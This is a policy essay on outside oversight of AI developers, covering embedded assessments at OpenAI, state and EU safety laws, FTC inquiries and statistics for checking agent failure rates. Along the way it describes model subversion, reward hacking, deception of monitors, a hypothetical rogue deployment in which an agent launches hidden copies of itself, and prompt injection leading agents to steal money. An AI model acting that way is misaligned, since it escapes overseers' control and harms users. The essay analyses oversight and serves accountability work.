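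Apollo planned to send six people for four months to test four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some results over others. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organizations have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors.

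*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts of earlier tests, and run some tests of their own.

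Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will instead help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. It will publish some of what it learns.

An employee can usually see much more than any of these groups. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An evaluator might therefore read the official description of a monitor without seeing engineers' complaints about what it misses.

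Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assessment, said the groups were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. Ahmad's and Transluce's descriptions can both be true, but Altman's promise covered the breadth of access as well as its depth. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

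### Who controls access and publication

Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

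That last right is valuable because if OpenAI withheld the records of a particular test, readers would at least know that Transluce had wanted them.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can read it first and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under such a rule, an assessor who had found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra could not have published them, because OpenAI never released the model. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so someone other than the company's executives will see them.

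Apollo has a useful protection against excessive redaction. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo can't publish anything based on what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo would need to find the gap in the monitor's records or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken gossip, but also gives it influence over whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI's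 employees know.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols that include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before someone can move between two related jobs. The case for such rules is clearest with Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still help OpenAI make its models safer, but the public has less reason to treat its findings as an independent check.

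Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a workspace. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still has a reason to keep a good relationship with OpenAI, because the two intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled its terms. Agreeing on the next assessment in advance would reduce that pressure.

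### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo publicly complained about the programme less than three weeks after it began. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence a decision while talks were ongoing.

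The word "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to provide more later. But with the access Meinke described, Apollo could hardly test the claims it was assessing. It might learn whether one part of training rewarded subversion, but it would need records of internal use to check the claim that models have not attempted subversion during that use. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

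The public heard about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". The excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 made the terms of a contract confidential, so having this right is progress. But it doesn't give Apollo the missing records, and negotiation can take up much of a team's four months.

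### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's earlier pilot covered more companies. In February and March 2026, it studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also supplied private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

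METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose, so a company could keep a piece of evidence out of the public report that followed. The public report also drew on METR's own tests of public models and on published research. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and tokens, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

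In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR mainly concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a "rogue deployment" on a minimal scale, and plausibly had a motive to do so. In a rogue deployment, agents operate by themselves and no person knows about it. For example, an agent that manages computing jobs might start extra copies of itself and label them as routine tests. METR was assessing whether agents could start a rogue deployment, and did not report that any had.

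The pilot examined whole companies instead of particular models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of product releases. This approach makes sense because a company can change its monitoring or give its agents new permissions between releases. Asking four rivals for the same kinds of access also makes it easier to notice if one of them provides less, as long as METR can disclose the difference.

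METR sometimes tests models without the developer's involvement, as it did with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It can then publish without anyone's approval, but it can't see internal records. An evaluator that works with a company gives up some of that freedom, but this can be worthwhile because it learns things it could not discover alone. In November, METR published a report on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR says the report raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new rules.

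### Testing by the US government

The US government made agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Meta came under pressure to sign one too. OpenAI had been working with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation since at least 2025.

A June executive order then called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the system amounts to licensing in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

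Unlike METR and Apollo, the government can therefore keep a model off the market, which gives companies a strong reason to cooperate with its testing. Thirty days is also enough time to run many automated tests, though the period is "up to" 30 days and could be much shorter.

The public learns very little from this testing. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials have good reason to keep the details of a cyberattack test secret, but they could still publish which models they tested, which subjects the tests covered and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

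Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted public oversight, arguing that the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. OpenAI says companies can keep themselves safe by hosting outside groups such as Apollo. The government may lack expertise, but hosting outside groups works only if they get enough access to evaluate the models. Some states require audits by law.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

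Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the decision to fire them was related to their raising safety concerns. The researchers deny mishandling information. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. They also feared that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety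 commitment, which the company denied.

The outside organisation in the dispute was METR. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. These accounts could both be true, since an employee could have permission to work with an evaluator and still share something the company had not cleared. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and which rule it broke, but OpenAI has reason not to publish what they shared.

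On 8 October, the researchers published an open letter to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been integral to their work (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the case exposes the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but regardless of who was right, employees who are unsure what got their colleagues fired may avoid evaluators altogether.

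OpenAI announced its agreement with METR and the other assessors less than seven weeks after the dismissals became public. Under Apollo's terms, assessors contacted by an employee who is not on an approved list must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an engineer who knows about an embarrassing gap in the monitoring may not be on the list, and will hesitate to contact them if the company will hear about it.

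One argument for an approved list is that employees on it know they may talk to the assessors, which could protect them from the kind of dispute Korbak described. OpenAI also has secrets to protect, and it would be less willing to let outsiders in if any conversation could reveal them. OpenAI might do better to keep the list for routine meetings and give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns with the assessors, with a written promise not to punish anyone for using it. It could still forbid the assessors to publish trade secrets.

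### Whether anyone tests the agent that people buy

None of the three arrangements is known to test a consumer agent as sold. OpenAI says its first embedded assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". METR's pilot covered agents that companies use themselves, and the US agreements and executive order cover models. The evaluators could do all of this work well without testing whether a dot can be tricked into forwarding a user's email.

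GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments start with the monitoring, security controls and permissions of internal agents, and with model alignment. It also calls for continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An agent inside an AI company may be able to reach valuable code or influence the training of its successor, so a fault there could do much more damage than an error that sends a parcel to the wrong address. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people.

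Some findings will still matter to customers. If Transluce discovers that OpenAI's tests miss a kind of deception, a dot running on the same model might deceive its user in that way. If METR finds behavior that the monitors overlooked, OpenAI may improve the monitors in its products. But these assessments will not show whether an approval request states the right price, whether a connector gives an agent access to more of a mailbox than the user expected, or whether a note saved in October leads to a mistake in December.

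Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, an earlier consumer agent, in 2025, it had outside experts test a version that would answer even harmful requests. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios and judged how much the agent could help a novice. The exercise went beyond a fixed list of questions, but it did not cover everyday errors. Meta's plan to let security firms audit the code of Muse Confidential VM is closer to a test of a finished product. The audit should help establish whether the user's data stays private, but not whether Muse carries out tasks correctly, such as booking the right flight.

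Embedded assessors would be well placed to test a finished agent. An outsider with one free account would need more than 57 years to make the 300,000 purchases required to check Muse for very rare failures. With 1,000 such accounts from Meta, imitation mailboxes and a shop that took no real money, an embedded assessor could make those purchases in three weeks, half the length of Transluce's pilot. The assessor could plant hidden instructions in some of the shop's pages, compare each approval request with the order that followed, and check the audit trail against Meta's records. The assessor would not need to read any customer's email or see an unreleased model, so Meta would have fewer secrets to redact.

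## Laws that turn safety statements into duties

Unlike outside evaluations, which take place on terms a company has accepted, laws apply whether or not the company agrees to them. Disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to publish certain information about their models or give it to regulators. US consumer protection law instead leaves a company free to decide what to claim about a product, but a false or unsupported claim can be unlawful.

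### Who must disclose, and what

The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A business that builds an agent on someone else's model is not that model's developer, so these duties would not apply to the people who maintain OpenClaw.

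California's SB 53 was the first of these laws. It requires a large developer to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include this information in a system card.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same publication rules but gives companies less time to report incidents. Large developers must also register with a new state office and help pay for it.

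Illinois's SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly independent audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
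| What they must publish | Safety framework; risk summary with each new model | Safety framework; risk summary with each new model | The same, plus the audit report | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly | No, but the code usually calls for outside evaluation |
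| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

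The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show compliance with the Act. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, and must show compliance another way. Under the code, the AI Office receives a developer's full framework and model reports, while the public may get only summaries.

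Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers write, through an audit that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move beyond documents that developers create themselves. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may stop it from copying them or taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

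These rights are firmer than those Apollo Research had at OpenAI, where the two disagreed about the scope of the work after it had begun. But the Illinois auditor checks whether a company has met its legal duties, such as following its own framework, and could find Meta fully compliant with the Act without learning how often Muse books the wrong flight.

### What changes when a framework becomes binding

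In all three states, a large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework. The company's promises therefore become duties that the state's attorney general can enforce, but vague promises are hard to enforce. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows a release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they did not. A promise to publish a particular document is much easier to enforce, so the Midas Project's complaint about missing OpenAI risk assessments is more serious under SB 53 than it would have been before.

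Companies can still change their frameworks without anyone's permission, but they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. A developer could drop a promise to stop development, as Meta did in April 2026, as long as it gave a reason.

The laws would probably settle a dispute like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google offered to the public as a preview weeks before publishing a model card. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the risk summary by the day it makes a new frontier model, meaning one above the computing threshold, available for others to use. It exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google could argue that a preview is a form of evaluation, but that argument would be weak for a product it promoted to everyone as its most capable model.

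The laws do much less about new products built on existing models. A developer must produce a new report only for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. When OpenAI launched dots on GPT-6 Astra, it arguably created a new product without modifying the model. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited", which is a fair description for someone choosing an agent.

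The New York State Assembly's version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office consider extra reporting and publication requirements. However, these would have to serve the purposes of the Act, which is about catastrophes.

California and Illinois also protect employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were in a dispute over communications with METR, so this protection might not have helped them even if they had been warning of a catastrophe.

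### Whether exposed photos would require a report

Suppose a user asks an agent to share pictures of a child's birthday party with the grandparents. The agent publishes the user's whole photo library at a public web address, including pictures of a rash meant for a doctor, and strangers copy the photos before anyone notices.

The three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define it in the same four ways:

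- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

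The first definition doesn't apply because the photos are not model weights. One family's photos also fall far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The agent may have been out of control in the ordinary sense, but the third definition doesn't apply because nobody suffered a bodily injury. Hiding the mistake from the company's monitors would meet the fourth definition only if the deception also pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe.

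So none of the three laws would require a report. They probably wouldn't require one for the real incident either, in which a Meta employee said Muse had got around guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos.

The result could change if a stalker used the photos to find the user's home and attacked her. A lawyer might then argue that loss of control had caused bodily injury. The company would reply that the agent had misunderstood an instruction and that the stalker had caused the injury.

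Large thefts are more likely to qualify. A prompt injection that made agents take $900 from each of 1.2 million users would cause $1.08 billion in losses. This could count as a catastrophic risk if the agents acted without meaningful human supervision, the same conduct by a person would be theft, and a court treated all the payments as a single incident. The states' threshold is far lower than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

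The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and can include a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the protection of personal data. The exposed photos could therefore qualify, and the code would then call for a report within 15 days. However, the AI Office might consider one family's case too small or blame the product's software rather than the model. The EU's general data protection law is more likely to require a report. It requires a company responsible for personal data to report a breach to a privacy regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. That law would not have helped Muse's first customers, because Meta launched Muse only in the United States. American states have their own breach laws, but these mostly cover information such as social security numbers and bank details, so they often don't cover family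 photos.

Customers might not learn of even a reportable incident, because the three states exempt incident reports from public records laws and will publish only an annual report of anonymised, combined information. California's first annual report is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

### How deception law tests a safety claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. It can act against practices that are unfair or deceptive, including misleading users, as Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, explains. Under a policy the agency adopted in 1983, it asks three questions about a possible deception:

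1. What would a customer acting reasonably take the statement to mean? The FTC considers the overall impression, including anything important the company left out.
2. Is that meaning likely to mislead? A factual claim can be deceptive because it is false, or because the company had no reasonable basis for it at the time. A company that says tests prove something must have those tests.
3. Is the claim material, meaning likely to affect the customer's decision? The agency usually presumes that an express claim is.

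The FTC doesn't have to show that a company meant to deceive anyone. In 2025, for example, it accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general writing.

Meta's statement that Muse asks before it makes a purchase is specific. A reasonable customer would take it to mean that Muse will not spend money without permission, at least in normal use. The claim is material because people care whether software can spend their money. To decide whether it was misleading, the FTC could examine Meta's purchase records and the tests it ran before launch, including tests with planted instructions. The employee's report of an unauthorised Airbnb booking would be a reason to investigate, but one failure among millions of purchases might not make the statement deceptive, especially since Meta also warned that Muse would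 make mistakes. Thousands of unapproved purchases a day, or a lack of any serious testing, would make a stronger case for deception.

Meta also predicted that Muse's mistakes would be "much less frequent" because of its safety systems. The FTC would have trouble with the first question, because Meta did not say what it was comparing Muse with and could choose the reading that best fits its evidence. Meta might also call the statement puffery, the legal term for praise so general that no reasonable customer relies on it. That defence isn't certain to work. If the FTC showed that most customers took the sentence to mean that Muse makes fewer mistakes than other agents, Meta would need evidence for that comparison.

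The FTC is not known to have challenged either statement. It can also act against a practice as unfair, without relying on any claim the company made, if the practice causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. That power could matter if an agent's maker had promised nothing about photos. But the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It normally obtains an order to stop and can seek penalties if the company disobeys.

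The bans on false statements in the three state laws cover only materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. A false claim about purchase approvals would fall under consumer protection law.

### The FTC's demands in 2026

News of an FTC inquiry into AI companies came out on 30 September 2026. The agency had begun it earlier in the year, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The inquiry includes METR even though it sells no chatbot. Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before the news broke, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

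On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi reports that each was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An investigator could use the marketing and incident records to compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time, which outsiders have rarely been able to do. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

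On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC planned to send demands to more organisations later. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

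The inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it may have little to do with personal agents. The FTC is not known to have sent document demands to Meta, Google or Microsoft, and it has not publicly accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law. But on the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

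### Whether liability encourages vague claims

Deception law can encourage a company's lawyers to prefer vague safety claims to specific ones. "Muse asks before it makes a purchase" exposes Meta to more risk than a sentence about keeping users in control, or than Google's statement that Spark is "designed to ask you first." The most cautious course is to publish no figures. If every company reasoned this way, customers would get fewer false claims but also less information, and the company with the best results might disclose as little as the one with the worst.

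Mandatory disclosure reduces this problem. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish something about catastrophic risk with every new frontier model, so a candid company is less likely to look worse than its rivals merely because it was the only one to speak. The bans on false statements apply to these disclosures, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest test result that later turns out to be too optimistic should therefore not violate them.

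The state laws are an incomplete answer because they leave much of the wording to the companies. In California and Illinois, a framework must describe how a developer "approaches" a list of subjects, and general language can satisfy that requirement. New York's law is stricter, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same subjects, but the developer still chooses what to measure. Making frameworks enforceable could even encourage vagueness, since a company can't be fined for breaking a promise it has deleted. Meta dropped its promise to stop development less than four months after SB 53 took effect. There is no evidence that the law was the reason, but the deletion made sense as a legal precaution. A legislature could counter this by prescribing what companies must measure as well as which subjects they must write about.

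### Objections about cost and trade secrets

Opponents of state AI laws argue that compliance takes money and staff away from research and is hardest on small firms. Lawmakers accepted part of this argument. A California State Assembly committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to an earlier draft of SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. New York's original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended version cut both maximums by 90%.

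For a platform company, the remaining fines are small. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or about $1 million every four minutes. The risk of bad publicity and of having to disclose documents in court is probably a stronger reason to comply. An EU fine could be much larger, since 3% of turnover would be $3 billion for a company with $100 billion in sales.

A better version of the cost objection is that state laws duplicate one another. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging "patchwork" of state rules. A developer might have to file separate incident reports with offices in three states. The laws limit this duplication by using nearly identical definitions and by allowing a suitable federal reporting standard to replace their own. The federal government may instead try to remove the state laws. Davis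 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Not all companies oppose the state laws. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement.

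Companies fear that detailed reports would help rivals copy their methods and help attackers find weaknesses. All three states allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is a reasonable compromise for the details of a cyberattack test, but it lets the developer decide first what counts as a secret, and in California and New York no independent auditor routinely checks that decision. The companies' objection is much weaker for ordinary failures, because a competitor would learn very little about how to build an agent from the number of purchases it made without permission.

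## Disclosures that would let an outsider check a safety claim

Disclosure laws leave AI companies free to choose most of what they measure. OpenAI accepted a more demanding principle, at least in general terms, when it said in September 2026 that decisions about how AI should advance must rest on evidence that people outside the leading laboratories can examine (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). For a personal agent, the most useful evidence would be how often it does serious harm and how carefully the company looked for that harm.

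### The parts of a checkable claim

The claim "Our agent keeps you in control" is not checkable, because nobody can say what would disprove it. A company could replace it with this: "From 1 to 30 June, version 2.4 of our agent, on its default settings, made 200,000 purchases, six of them without the user's approval. We compared every card charge with our approval records, and an outside laboratory inspected both." The new claim has five parts:

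- a defined version of the product, including its model, tools and settings
- a defined harm, in this case a purchase without approval
- a measured rate with its denominator, the number of chances the agent had to fail
- the conditions of the test, such as who used the agent and how the company looked for failures
- someone outside the company who can repeat the test or inspect the evidence

A company that doesn't say which version of an agent its safety claim covers can answer every complaint by saying that it has since updated the agent. If it doesn't define what counts as harm, it can decide case by case that a misdirected email was the user's fault.

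A reported failure rate depends heavily on its denominator. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions per task and fails badly once in every 100,000 actions. It then fails badly once in every 2,000 tasks, and someone who gives it 20 tasks a month has about a 1% chance of a bad failure each month. A company could honestly advertise any of these figures and would probably pick the first.

An outsider needs more than a precise number to check a safety claim. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards at each stage from training to public release. One of them stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This limit is much better than a promise to stop models quickly, because a single shutdown that took a minute would disprove it. To confirm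 it, an outsider would need to know how many shutdowns OpenAI had timed and under what conditions, and either see the records or be allowed to order a shutdown.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each action an agent takes has the same small chance, p, of going seriously wrong. Suppose also that each action is an independent trial, meaning that its result doesn't affect the others. The chance that n actions in a row all go well is then (1 − p)^n. As with the 1,000 test purchases from Muse, the calculation rules out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is called the 95% upper bound, and it satisfies this equation:

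(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so pn is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n.

In a hypothetical release, a company gives an agent to 10,000 people, and the agent takes 20 actions a day for each of them for 30 days, or 6 million actions in total. If none of these actions goes seriously wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 6 million, or 1 in 2 million. If the company then opened the agent to 100 million people who used it in the same way, it would take 60 billion actions a month, and a failure rate at that bound would mean 30,000 serious failures a month.

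The danger of expanding after a month without failures comes mostly from the size of the expansion. The number of failures still possible in the next month is about three times the factor by which the number of actions grows. A company that expands tenfold could therefore still have about 30 failures, and one that expands 10,000-fold could have 30,000. The true failure rate could be far lower, or even zero, but a clean first month can't rule out that many failures.

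| Users in a clean 30-day stage | Actions | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in the next month after a tenfold expansion | Possible failures in the next month after opening to 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 million | 1 in 2 million | 30 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 60 million | 1 in 20 million | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 600 million | 1 in 200 million | 30 | 300 |
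| 10 million | 6 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 30 | 30 |

With these figures, a company could reach 100 million users after four months without a failure, and never risk more than about 30 failures in a month. Few companies would manage that. A single failure in the first stage would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 1.3 million. The company would presumably fix the fault, but it should then restart the count, because the earlier actions tested a different version.

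The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If people notice only a tenth of them, the upper bound is ten times higher, at 1 in 200,000, and 100 million users could suffer 300,000 serious failures a month. A company can estimate how many failures it misses by planting known errors in test accounts. If it plants 200 misdirected emails and its monitoring catches 20, it is probably missing about nine in ten real errors, provided the planted ones resemble them.

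Actions are also less independent than the formula assumes. Suppose a fault affects only people with an unusual calendar setting, but causes every action the agent takes for them to fail. A month without failures among 10,000 people then shows only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 people have that setting. Among 100 million users, there could still be 30,000 people with it, and at 600 actions each they could experience 18 million failures in a month. A company can reduce this risk by choosing early users with varied devices, languages and habits. Starting with subscribers to its most expensive plan won't necessarily provide that variety.

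### Why the calculation fails against attackers

An attacker tries a planted instruction, sees how the agent responds, and rewrites it until it works. If every attempt had a fixed 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% in ten attempts and about 63% in 100. An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often.

Once an attacker finds an attack that works, the failure rate among the people they target could rise from almost zero to almost 100% overnight. Earlier trials without failures don't rule this out, because they didn't include the new attack.

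A company learns especially little about attackers from a small first stage. The mailboxes of 10,000 people are a much less valuable target than those of 100 million, so a month without a successful attack may mean that no skilled attacker tried. To learn more, a company has to pay people to attack the agent, and it should report how many testers took part, how long they had, what they knew about the defences and how often they succeeded. These results give a customer some idea of how much work a successful attack would take, though they don't give an upper bound on failures in ordinary use.

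### Which disclosures companies could make

Seven kinds of disclosure would give outsiders most of the evidence they need to check a safety claim. Several would take little effort, but the platform companies have published almost none of them for their personal agents.

| Disclosure | Main cost to the company | Whether platform companies do it, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System card for the agent | Repeating tests when the product changes | OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent in 2025; none known for Muse, dots or Spark |
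| Prompt-injection results after repeated attempts | Skilled attackers' time | None known for Muse, dots or Spark |
| Conditions for widening access | Possible delays to a launch | None known for Muse, dots or Spark |
| Incidents per million actions | Monitoring, and staff to judge each case | OpenAI reports some individual incidents; no rate known for any of the three agents |
| Approval and override rates | Small, if the software already records approvals | None known for Muse, dots or Spark |
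| Dated change log | Small | Partly, through announcements of new features |
| Safety case | Specialists' time, and delays if reviewers object | OpenAI is introducing them for training; Google requires them for some models |

### Tests of the complete agent

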